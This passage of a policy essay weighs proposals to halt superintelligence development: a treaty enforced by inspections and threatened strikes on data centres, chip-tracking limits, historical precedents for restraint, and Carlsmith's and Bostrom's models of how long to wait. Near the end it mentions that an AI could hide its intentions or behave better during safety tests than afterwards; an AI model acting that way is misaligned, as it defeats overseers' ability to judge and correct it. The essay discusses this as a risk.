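A government that suspected another of cheating would first ask it for an explanation. The accused government would have to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the council could order a challenge inspection of the suspected site, and the country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council raised the limit.

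The council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country check the other with its own intelligence services, which would receive everything the agency learns. A veto would also look suspicious. But the two countries whose violations would matter most could still keep inspectors out, at least for a while.

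When the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. Members can also restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and take the matter to the UN Security Council. If these measures fail, or if there is no time for them, the treaty allows "protective actions", which include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. A government that takes such action must publicly state its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government, and the other members promise not to retaliate. These rules apply to countries that never joined as well as to members. Abecassis has since presented the agreement as a defensive military coalition, and compares it to former enemies uniting against an urgent common threat.

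The treaty threatens force explicitly, on the theory that a clear threat is less likely to need carrying out. The precedents cited for this include sanctions against Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on its uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case, stronger countries acted against one without nuclear weapons. These examples make the threat fairly credible against a small country that tries to build superintelligence, but they are poor evidence for what would happen if China or the United States broke the ban. Neither would be likely to accept the bombing of its data centres as a legitimate protective action, even if it had signed the treaty. The treaty also relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, and lawyers dispute whether that right covers an attack on a threat that is still some way off.

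So between the two leading members, enforcement would mostly depend on both governments fearing superintelligence, whoever built it. The inspections would then reassure governments that already wanted to comply. This is a reasonable purpose, but a more limited one than the language about protective actions suggests.

### What inspectors can do already

MIRI's researchers have an interest in finding their own plan workable. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements, including MIRI's. Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which is separate from MIRI but also concerned about human extinction, so their paper is an outside check by sympathetic people. It divides enforcement into preventing misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding hidden chips.

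Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two tasks to be technically manageable even if the compute limits fall, partly because each has a crude last resort. Authorities can cut the power to a monitored data centre and halt production at the few factories that make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten don't assess whether law, business or national pride would get in the way, and those may well be bigger obstacles than the engineering.

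Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limits fall. They draw on surveys by the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI used public sources to locate 15% of them in particular facilities. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, leaving 4.5 million, about 1.1 million of them attributed to China. Some of the rest belong to known smaller companies, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

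Governments could do better than this, since they can demand sales records and use spies, and Epoch's survey covered only large facilities. But satellites reliably find only sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and the treaty's limit is over 600 times smaller. To find sites between those sizes, authorities would depend on paperwork and informants, and they could never be sure they had found them all. Whether this matters depends on the margin described earlier. A thousand hidden H100s could exceed 10^24 FLOP in under two weeks, but would need more than three years to reach 10^26. With 2025 methods, even 10^26 FLOP would probably not produce a superintelligence.

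Physical inspection is the oldest and most developed way to check chips once inspectors have found them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the available tools, rates it as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The survey also reports that the most demanding level of auditing, which adds continuous monitoring for deliberate deception, isn't yet feasible.

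Instruments that might replace some inspectors are at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes AI verification as a recently emerged field and proposes a device that records a cluster's network traffic for inspectors, but the device is still a schematic design. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), researchers measured the electrical current of a single Nvidia H200 while it did training, inference and unrelated work. That is a useful laboratory test, but a large data centre has tens of thousands of chips and an owner who may not cooperate.

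Security features built into the chips could eventually let inspectors check them remotely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing versions that could withstand a capable government would take two to five years, and say they know of no significant progress since. Engineers would then have to fit the features to existing chips or wait for new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic overall, though Scher co-wrote it, so it adds little independent support. It concludes that governments could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, given substantial political will and some cooperation from the countries under inspection.

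An early agreement would therefore depend mostly on human inspectors in data centres. If they can't check a chip properly, the treaty requires its owner to switch it off, so immature verification technology could make the ban more expensive without weakening it. In practice, though, governments with thousands of idle chips would be tempted to accept weaker checks.

All this work concerns training, and checking inference is much harder. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, as Peter Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, his later paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. If an existing model were dangerous, inspectors would have to control every small cluster that could run it. Deleting the model wouldn't be enough, since no government could prove to its rivals that it had destroyed every copy.

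Peter Barnett and his colleagues could keep their agreement narrow only because they assumed that no dangerous model exists yet. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help people build a dangerous successor. In August 2025 the group judged that existing systems didn't seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much, and in 2026 Barnett still treated existing systems as safe to leave running. Each new generation of models makes that judgement harder to defend. If it is already wrong, a treaty signed now would have to be considerably more intrusive than their draft.

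### If the halt had no end

Scher and colleagues want a halt that ends with the safe introduction of superintelligence, not a permanent ban. Before that happens, they suggest, researchers would need years of demonstrated success at making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and broad agreement that the methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues say this might take decades, and that preparing for a long halt is prudent because leaders could always shorten it.

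The legal text is more open-ended. The treaty has "unlimited duration", as many treaties do, and no condition that would end it automatically, so the halt could continue for ever without the treaty being amended. A country may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its covered chips and chip-making machines. Other countries may still attack it if it tries to build superintelligence after leaving.

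The authors also accept that the agreement might fail, particularly because of countries that refuse to join and secret projects run by member governments. They find it hard to predict how well their safeguards would work against either. They imagine leaders eventually having to decide whether a secret project is more dangerous than cancelling the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

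Some parts of the regime would get easier with time. AI chips are useful for only a few years, so a hidden stockpile would lose value as long as inspectors kept track of new chips. The search for old chips looks like the weakest part of the plan in its first year, but it might hardly matter after twenty years. Engineers would also have time to finish the remote checks.

Other parts would get harder. Tracking new chips is practical because so few companies can make them, and Peter Barnett thinks this is unlikely to change soon because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. This supports the feasibility of a twenty-year halt, but not of a permanent one. Barnett also thinks governments could recover if a country refused inspections or someone defeated the monitoring, but would have difficulty recovering if they lost track of large numbers of chips. He considers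 it almost impossible to undo the discovery of a much cheaper training method or the creation of a dangerous model. A permanent regime could survive any number of refused inspections or monitoring failures, but a single discovery or model of that kind might end it.

A permanent ban would therefore depend more on stopping research than on counting chips. Scher and colleagues say that if methods kept improving, home computers would eventually become dangerous. They aren't sure that anyone could monitor them, and they think it would be wrong to try. Matthew Barnett expects the police state to begin at this point. A temporary halt might end before then, but governments enforcing a permanent one might eventually have to choose between giving it up and monitoring home computers, which its own designers consider wrong.

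Permanence would also weaken the case for keeping the AI industry. Scher and colleagues considered having governments dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that the extra safety wasn't clearly worth losing the benefits of current AI, since inspectors could watch the chips instead. That is sensible for a temporary halt. Under a permanent ban, though, a government could at any point over the centuries expel the inspectors from a large data centre and start a forbidden training run the same day. Anyone who wanted the ban to last for ever would therefore have good reason to close every large data centre.

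## The view that ordinary law and social norms could keep AI stopped

Governments have frozen whole industries before without becoming police states, though closing every large data centre would be a drastic use of state power. Jeffrey Heninger based an argument on these precedents in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published in 2023 by AI Impacts, a research group that looks to history for evidence about AI. He was answering Matthew Barnett, Nora Belrose and the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander thought that without AI, humanity had at least an even chance of dying out or declining seriously within a century.

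Heninger thinks regulation could stop AI as it stopped new nuclear power plants in the United States. After 1978, the country built none until 2023, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its rules until new reactors weren't worth building. The rest of the economy kept growing. Heninger suggests that someone told of this halt in 1978 might have guessed that it would take a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a tyrannical world authority. He takes Alexander's worries about engineered diseases and political decay seriously, but thinks none of them comes close to a 50% chance of disaster. He would not avoid those dangers by accepting the 20% chance of extinction that Alexander assigns to AI.

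### Reactors that became too expensive to build

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (Heninger, AI Impacts, 2023) reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Rule changes during construction were especially damaging. Of the US reactors started after 1978, only two have been completed, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where construction began in 2013.

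Heninger estimates what the country gave up by supposing that cheaper reactors had replaced coal for a fifth of its electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year. At $20 per megawatt-hour, this would save $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent around 20,000 deaths. Replacing natural gas instead would have saved very little money and about 2,000 lives. Enforcement needed only licensing officials, inspectors and courts. They did not have to search private homes, because nobody can build a power station unnoticed.

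Regulation may not be the only thing that held back nuclear power. According to The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?*, General Electric and Westinghouse sold reactors far below cost in the mid-1960s, hoping that costs would later fall, and lost more than a billion dollars between them. Nuclear power was therefore less attractive than its early prices suggested.

The American halt also applied only in the United States. France turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis and gets about 70% of its electricity from it. Italy had closed all its plants by 1990, and 94% of its voters rejected new ones in 2011. An opponent of nuclear power can count Italy as a success despite France's plants, but an opponent of superintelligence couldn't count one country's ban as a success if another country built it. Heninger's colleague Rick Korzekwa raises this problem in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable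 technologies from being pursued?* Someone who worries about nuclear waste thinks two plants are roughly twice as bad as one, whereas a single powerful AI might endanger everybody. If so, AI rules that worked as well as the nuclear ones would still be inadequate.

The American freeze is now easing, partly because of AI. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) lists technology firms among the main backers of new plants, which they want to power their data centres. In May 2025 the White House ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, citing national security. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, trace that justification to a "purported AI arms race". AEI's *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* notes with approval that the Commission has begun to modernise some of its procedures. The rules held for over forty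 years while other fuels could do the same job, but politicians began to loosen them once a rich industry badly wanted the electricity.

### Research that scientists and ethics boards held back

Geoengineering is the deliberate cooling of the planet, most often by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The geoengineering study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* estimates its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and its worldwide benefit by mid-century at $1–10 trillion a year. A large country acting alone might gain about $10 billion a year.

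Hardly any law forbids solar geoengineering. Until 2006 climate scientists had a taboo on publishing about it, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then the Nobel-winning chemist Paul Crutzen wrote about it, and by 2009 more than fifty were appearing a year. Outdoor tests were harder to start. Researchers proposed two between 2010 and 2023 and carried out neither, because environmental groups campaigned against them and government funders followed the majority of climate scientists, who were opposed. Governments won't use a method that nobody has tested.

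The restraint on geoengineering is the most impressive of Heninger's cases, since it came almost entirely from disapproval. It is also fragile. A small American company released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico in 2022, and in 2025 a British government agency funded a programme that includes small outdoor experiments. Korzekwa doubts that a taboo of this kind would work on AI. Geoengineering was a tiny field at an early stage, where one prestigious scientist could change what was respectable. AI research already has a huge literature and many people who have staked their careers on it.

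Heninger gives human cloning and gene editing only a line each. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the cloned sheep in 1996 and Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018, yet nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. Many countries prohibit human cloning, and doctors who tried it would probably lose their careers even where it is legal. But there is little temptation to clone people. Heninger's example is an army that clones its best soldiers. The army would have to raise the clones for about eighteen years, and they might not want to enlist.

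Germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in ways its descendants inherit, is a better test because someone broke the rule. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Heninger counts this as restraint that worked, since he knows of no other researcher who has done it. The authorities used ordinary criminal law and didn't need to watch every fertility clinic. But they acted only after the babies were born, and waiting until a superintelligence exists might be too late. The editing also offered little benefit, because doctors already had safer ways to stop parents passing on HIV. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering only as a plausible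 case that the group hasn't investigated.

In a vaccine challenge trial, doctors deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to a disease. Such a trial can give an answer in two months, while ordinary trials wait for people to fall ill naturally. After several scandals over unethical experiments, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974, which created review boards to approve or reject studies on people. The public blames a board if volunteers die and gives it little credit if a vaccine arrives early, so boards are cautious.

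AI Impacts' *Vaccine Challenge Trials* (2023) estimates that faster challenge trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months and saved the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion. Some 38,000 people volunteered, but researchers ran the first such trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines. Heninger overstates the effect of regulation when he writes that it has nearly eliminated challenge trials. His own study says that review boards have approved dozens of them, and Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* describes them as standard practice for testing some vaccines, such as those for malaria. The boards slowed the use of a useful method without any police, but did not stop it.

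### Inventing and copying

Heninger thinks such halts can hold because a government can prevent an invention more easily than it can prevent copying. Most innovation in an industry comes from one or a few cities, which need educated people, capital, reliable law and some prospect of profit. If regulators destroy one of these clusters, it usually doesn't re-form abroad. Countries that still build reactors use types developed before 1970, which suggests the research didn't move abroad when American regulators got stricter. Once a technology exists, though, other countries know it works and can copy the designs. By Heninger's count, about ten countries have nuclear weapons, but only the United States and France developed them independently.

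This distinction favors a ban on superintelligence, because that would be a ban on invention. It helps less than it did in 2023, because by 2026 people all over the world were using capable AI models, including open-weight ones, and an inventor would start from those. If somebody built a superintelligence, copying it would take only a file transfer, whereas a country that steals a reactor design still has to build the reactor.

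Heninger concedes that researchers can work on AI remotely and that, as Barnett argues, whoever adopts it might gain enormously. He replies that governments can prosecute people based on where they live as well as where they work, and that the jurisdiction of American courts extends far beyond the country's borders. The cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried moved with his business to the Bahamas and still stood trial in the United States. Heninger also expects better training methods to arrive much more slowly once a long halt has sent money and talent to other industries. If he is right, this is a serious answer to Barnett's third premise.

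His other reply is less convincing now. In 2023 he argued that AI's economic promises wouldn't especially tempt politicians, who had no way to tell them from any other industry's hype. President Trump's reason for refusing a slowdown suggests that at least one government now believes those promises.

Korzekwa's biggest doubt about the AI Impacts studies is whether anyone was strongly tempted to pursue the technologies they examine. Nuclear power would have given millions of people cleaner air, but no company could have charged them for it. AI companies can charge for much of what their systems do. None of these precedents offered a decisive advantage in war, either. The US Navy kept putting reactors in submarines after American utilities stopped ordering them.

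### Forty generations

Heninger says most of his evidence comes from halts of about fifty years. He considers this evidence useful for thinking about a hundred-year halt but much less useful for a thousand-year one. Barnett partly agrees. He thinks ordinary regulation might hold AI back for fifty years, but that holding it back for a thousand would take something more dramatic.

Heninger doubts that a police state would do any better over a thousand years. In his model, people build an institution that lasts for a generation, then convince the next generation to keep it. If they fail, the institution's strength doesn't matter, because even a police state falls apart when its own elite stops believing in it. He therefore expects institutions with less force but more persuasive power to last longer. The model assumes that rulers will always need many willing people to carry out their orders,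 which may stop being true if machines can do the policing.

Even a small chance that each generation will drop the ban adds up over a thousand years. Suppose a generation is 25 years and each one has a 95% chance of keeping the ban, regardless of what the others did. The ban has about a 90% chance of lasting fifty years (0.95^2) but a 13% chance of lasting a thousand (0.95^40). With a 99% chance per generation, it has a 67% chance of lasting a thousand. Real generations aren't independent, and an old custom may be harder to drop than a new one. But a ban would probably survive its first fifty years at either rate, so we can't tell from Heninger's precedents which rate is closer to the truth.

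Another difficulty is that if a ban on superintelligence worked, people three centuries later would have no recent disaster to cite in its defense. By contrast, Korzekwa observes that opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima accident, and critics of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men's syphilis untreated.

### People who would never build it

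Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* that nobody can guarantee lasting control over a superintelligence. If he is right, researchers can never meet the safety conditions that would end a pause, and the only safe course is not to build one. He devotes most of the book to why control would fail and very little to how governments would police a ban.

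UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) contrasts the civil disobedience of the protest group Stop AI with the usual approach of AI safety campaigners, who work with companies and governments from the inside. In its written proposal, Stop AI asks governments to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, starting with those trained on more than 10^25 FLOP, and to track computer hardware as they track nuclear supplies. A new federal agency would enforce this in the United States and hire only people who believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. While in force, this hiring rule would keep the agency loyal to the ban, but it wouldn't persuade anyone outside the agency.

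The group also wants to lower the limit to 10^12 FLOP, as a precaution against better methods. One H100 can do that in about a thousandth of a second, so the rule would forbid almost any useful neural network and would apply to ordinary laptops. Stop AI compares the figure to the speed of IBM's Watson computer, and has probably confused operations per second with total operations. It accepts that a quick transition might cause "infrastructure collapse", but prefers that to extinction. It would forbid AI in mass surveillance and protect free speech, which rules out anything like Bostrom's freedom tag. Yet it would also ban all AI-generated text and images and destroy existing copies "everywhere", and it doesn't explain who would look for them.

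Stop AI's plan for other countries rests mostly on hope. The group intends to mobilise 3.5% of Americans in peaceful protest, a threshold it takes from research on movements that overthrew governments, and then to help people in China and Russia resist their governments if necessary. A movement of that size might get a law passed, but a permanent ban would need support long after the protests ended, whereas overthrowing a government takes one successful campaign.

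*Automation and its Discontents* (Sterri and Skjelbred, 2025) discusses an argument by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that humanity may need a permanent ban on advanced AI research and that campaigners could use AI accidents to build support for one. Sterri and Skjelbred object that companies would dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and that a very large one might come too late. They would rather use workers' anger at rapid job losses, and they even consider letting automation speed up to provoke it, which they admit is ethically dubious. They recognise that enforcement needs lasting urgency or a moral consensus. Job losses seem unlikely to provide either, because a ban that worked would presumably stop most of them.

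A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closest to Heninger's ordinary law. Sanders announced it on September 3, 2026, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. The bill would create a federal department to monitor advanced systems throughout their life cycle and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), offenders could get up to 20 years in prison, and courts could dissolve companies that broke the ban. Abroad, the bill relies on negotiation and measures such as export controls.

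The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill has little chance in the present Congress. Even if it passed, any later Congress could repeal it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, said that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

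## The view that restraint should last years, not for ever

Some people want governments to be able to stop AI development but think stopping it permanently would be a mistake. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, defends this position in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that making AI safe takes time, and that everyone could die if developers don't have enough. He says that people who accept that developers could run short of time but still oppose all restraint are in effect planning to die if that happens.

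Carlsmith thinks a wise and well-coordinated world would probably spend several extra years on safety before building superintelligence. He wants governments to start preparing now to stop development, so that they can act if the evidence of danger gets stronger. But he thinks deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and he doubts that anyone could enforce such a decision well enough to carry it out. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which would profit if development resumed, so he has a possible conflict of interest, but much of his argument is a calculation that readers can check.

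### What a year of waiting costs

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Each year also brings some chance that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or another disaster will destroy humanity's future. Carlsmith puts this chance at 0.1%, or roughly 10% a century. If a safe superintelligence would end both dangers, delay has a cost, and waiting another year is worthwhile only if

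fall in the risk from AI > background risk added by the delay

Suppose a year of safety research cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 18%. This gain of two percentage points is much larger than the 0.75% of people who would die during the year or the 0.1% background risk to humanity, so waiting is worthwhile. Some years later, the same proportional progress might cut the chance from 2% to 1.8%. This gain of 0.2 points is smaller than the yearly death rate but larger than the background risk to humanity. Someone who cares only about people now alive should then stop waiting, while someone who cares mostly about future generations should continue.

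Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily reduce the risk fast enough to justify waiting for several years, though perhaps not for decades. The case for waiting depends less on the size of the risk than on how quickly it falls.

### Bostrom's surgical patient

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works through the problem in more detail but counts only people who are already alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient might die on the operating table, but might also die while waiting for a better surgeon. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With superintelligence, he supposes, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them 1,400 more years on average. If the only choices are to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it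 increases life expectancy when

(1 − chance of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any chance of catastrophe below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The answer changes if people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

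(death rate before launch − death rate after) ÷ (death rate before launch + rate of safety progress)

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19%.

Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, the constant rate at which people would have 40 years left on average. Carlsmith thinks this is too high, since only about 0.75% of people die in a given year. But today's population will die faster as it ages, so Bostrom's figure overstates how many people would die during a short delay, while Carlsmith's understates how many would die during a long one. The table shows the best waiting time when the risk starts at 50%. The second column comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the other two apply the same formula to Carlsmith's figures.

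| Yearly fall in AI risk | People now alive, 2.5% death rate | People now alive, 0.75% death rate | Humanity's survival, 0.1% background risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | 26 years | 170 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 20 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years |

None of these waits is permanent, but several last for decades, and one for more than a century. Carlsmith's preference for a halt lasting years therefore depends heavily on his doubts about enforcement. He thinks governments could restrict chips for a few years and possibly longer, but would struggle to check that their rivals had stopped looking for better training methods.

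Another reason Bostrom prefers short pauses is that he expects researchers to learn fastest once they have a finished system they can test before release. In one of his scenarios, developers take five years to build the system, after which safety research speeds up sharply. The best pause after they finish is 1.3 years if the risk was 50% at the start of the five years, and 5.7 years if it was 99%. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". However, the pause lengths depend on rates of progress he chose for illustration, and his plan requires a company or government to leave an enormously valuable machine switched off just after building it.

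Bostrom doesn't claim that his models settle what governments should do. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people. Critics objected that living people also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom replied that governments in practice spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. To test how much this matters, one commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the 9.4-year example, that would roughly double the wait and reduce the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

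Other critics complained that Bostrom pays too little attention to the chance that medicine could greatly extend life without superintelligence, though he accepts in the paper that such a breakthrough could justify much longer delays. A summary can easily omit these qualifications. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced the paper in his newsletter under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*), although he added that a pause near the end might make sense.

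A permanent ban is sometimes the best option in Bostrom's models. In the basic version, this happens when the risk is 99% and safety research makes no progress. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, a 50% risk is enough, again with no progress. Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks lasting control of a superintelligence is impossible, could therefore accept much of Carlsmith's reasoning and still want a permanent ban, because he would deny that research can keep reducing the risk.

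### A thousand years of background risk

A background risk of catastrophe of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% over a decade and 10% over a century. If it stayed constant for a thousand years, humanity would have only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe (0.999^1000). On these figures, a thousand-year ban is worse for humanity's survival than launching superintelligence immediately at a 50% risk. Waiting 38 years while the AI risk falls by a tenth each year gives about a 95% chance of survival.

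The 63% figure assumes that nothing else would lower the background risk. Carlsmith got his rough figure of 0.1% by rounding up the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6% a century for dangers other than AI. Ord's estimate would give 46% over a thousand years. Natural disasters can't account for much of either estimate, because humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. Most of the danger comes from weapons and technologies people have made, and people may be able to reduce it. If the risk halved every century, the total would level off at about 18%, however long the ban lasted, but if it doubled every century, the total would reach 50% within 300 years.

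Carlsmith and Bostrom both think the background risk may be rising, partly because AI could help people make biological weapons. But Carlsmith points out that AI systems well short of superintelligence could also help people defend themselves during a halt. A ban would allow some of this defensive work if it left current models in use rather than destroying them.

The calculation also assumes that a safe superintelligence would remove the background risk. Carlsmith doubts it would do so immediately and notes that it could create new dangers. If it removed only half the background risk, humanity would still face a 39% chance of catastrophe over the next thousand years. The ban would then add 24 percentage points of risk rather than 63, and the launch would have to be safer to be worthwhile.

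So the arithmetic doesn't prove that a permanent ban would end in disaster. But the ban's supporters would have to show that people could make nuclear war and engineered pandemics steadily less likely without superintelligence. That is possible, but a ban would do nothing by itself to bring it about, and it would have to keep working for a very long time.

### How much proof to ask for

Carlsmith wants any system of restraint to include green-lighting, which means approving further development once it is safe enough. He compares this to the "responsible scaling policies" of AI companies, which set safety standards for each new level of capability. Developers would show that the next step met the standard, regulators would decide whether to allow it, and the process would repeat at the next level.

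This design follows from Carlsmith's doubts about how long a halt could last. If it might fail after a few years, researchers need those years to study real AI systems, which a complete shutdown would prevent. He also thinks governments are more likely to accept a halt that can be lifted. He concedes that shutting everything down would be simpler, and might be the right first step if the danger were extreme. Under his design, rival countries would also have trouble agreeing on who should approve new systems.

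Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares would use the time differently. They want a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom observes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They hope to make some people much more intelligent first, so that those people can work out how to build it safely. Carlsmith expects most versions of this plan to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the enhancements, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research.

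He also objects to advocates who would keep a halt in place until researchers had a formal proof of safety or almost complete agreement. Suppose again that the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. It takes 37 years to reach 1% and another 22 years for each further tenfold reduction, and it never reaches zero. Going from 1% to 0.1% reduces the AI risk by 0.9 percentage points, but the extra 22 years add about 2.2 points of background risk. If the background estimate is right, a regulator who insisted on 0.1% would make humanity less safe overall.

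Matthew Barnett thinks companies might never meet a strict standard. Many researchers worry that an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination, and Barnett knows of no method that would rule this out. He doubts that companies could prove their systems safe within decades, or perhaps centuries, without a major advance in understanding how AI systems work internally. A law that required proof would then be a permanent ban, whatever lawmakers intended.

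Even a more modest standard would be hard to check. In one of Bostrom's models, an AI fails each safety test with a probability equal to its real risk. A system with a 95% risk soon fails one, but a system with a 10% risk passes nine tests out of ten. If the tests were independent, a system would have to pass more than thirty in a row before that record was 20 times as likely with a 1% risk as with a 10% risk. Even that evidence could be misleading if the AI behaved better during tests than afterwards.

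### How a pause gets extended

Barnett's estimate of a 10% to 50% chance of a long, open-ended halt includes halts that nobody planned. He describes three ways a halt could happen. Governments could openly pass an indefinite ban, as many have done for human cloning. They could keep extending a temporary pause. Or regulators could tighten the rules until advanced AI was legal but impractical to build, as they did with nuclear reactors in the United States.

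Germany is his example of an extended pause. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government ordered its oldest reactors shut down for three months. Parliament voted that summer to give up nuclear power, and the last plants closed in 2023. But Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out its reactors, and Angela Merkel's government had postponed the closures only in 2010. The shutdown revived a plan that already had wide support, so it is weak evidence that temporary bans persist by default.

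Barnett also cites the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing, which he says governments turned into law with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. He leaves out that the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States followed, so the moratorium had collapsed before the treaty.

His reasons for expecting an AI pause to persist are stronger than these examples. People who feared for their jobs, or who disliked change, might defend a pause that others had introduced for safety. If chips and training methods kept improving during the pause, companies could use all the improvements as soon as it ended, and AI might become much more capable almost overnight. The longer the pause lasted, the larger this jump could be, which would give governments more reason to extend the pause.

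A treaty that also restricted chips and research, as Scher and colleagues propose, would make the jump smaller. Governments could reduce it further by raising the training threshold in stages and testing new models at each stage. Carlsmith recommends something close to this, and it answers Barnett fairly well as long as the research restrictions are effective.

Bostrom describes another way postponement could repeat itself. Governments might delay superintelligence like a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. Or the people in charge might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, and their successors might then prefer to wait for the same reason.

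Bostrom expects competition to prevent a permanent halt in most cases, because somebody would lose patience and go ahead. A company that slows down while it leads the field can't wait for ever, since a rival will eventually catch up. But a tightly enforced global ban would remove that competition. He therefore thinks an international prohibition is more likely than a voluntary pause to become permanent, especially if a mass movement has taught people to regard the idea of superintelligence as shameful.

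### Pauses that ended

Some moratoria did end. In February 1975, the biologists who had halted certain recombinant-DNA experiments met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to its danger. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the following year and relaxed them as researchers gained experience. In 2014, the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, then allowed funding again in 2017 under a new review process.

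In both cases, researchers wanted to resume their work and officials had something to replace the ban with. The bans that lasted had less opposition. Hardly anyone was campaigning to clone people, and the 1963 treaty still let governments test bombs underground. Many rich and powerful people would want to end a halt on AI, so at least at first, it would probably not continue through inertia alone. After several decades, though, the AI industry might be too small to have much influence.

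Legislators could also include a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a fixed date unless they renew it. Carlsmith briefly mentions these clauses as one way to stop the institutions that enforce restraint from becoming entrenched. With a sunset clause, the people who want to continue the halt must win a vote, rather than the people who want to end it. This would matter most in a council that needed unanimous agreement to act, because any member could end the halt by refusing to renew it.

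Sunset clauses have a mixed record. A ten-year US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired on schedule in 2004. Congress set some surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then renewed several of them until 2020. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

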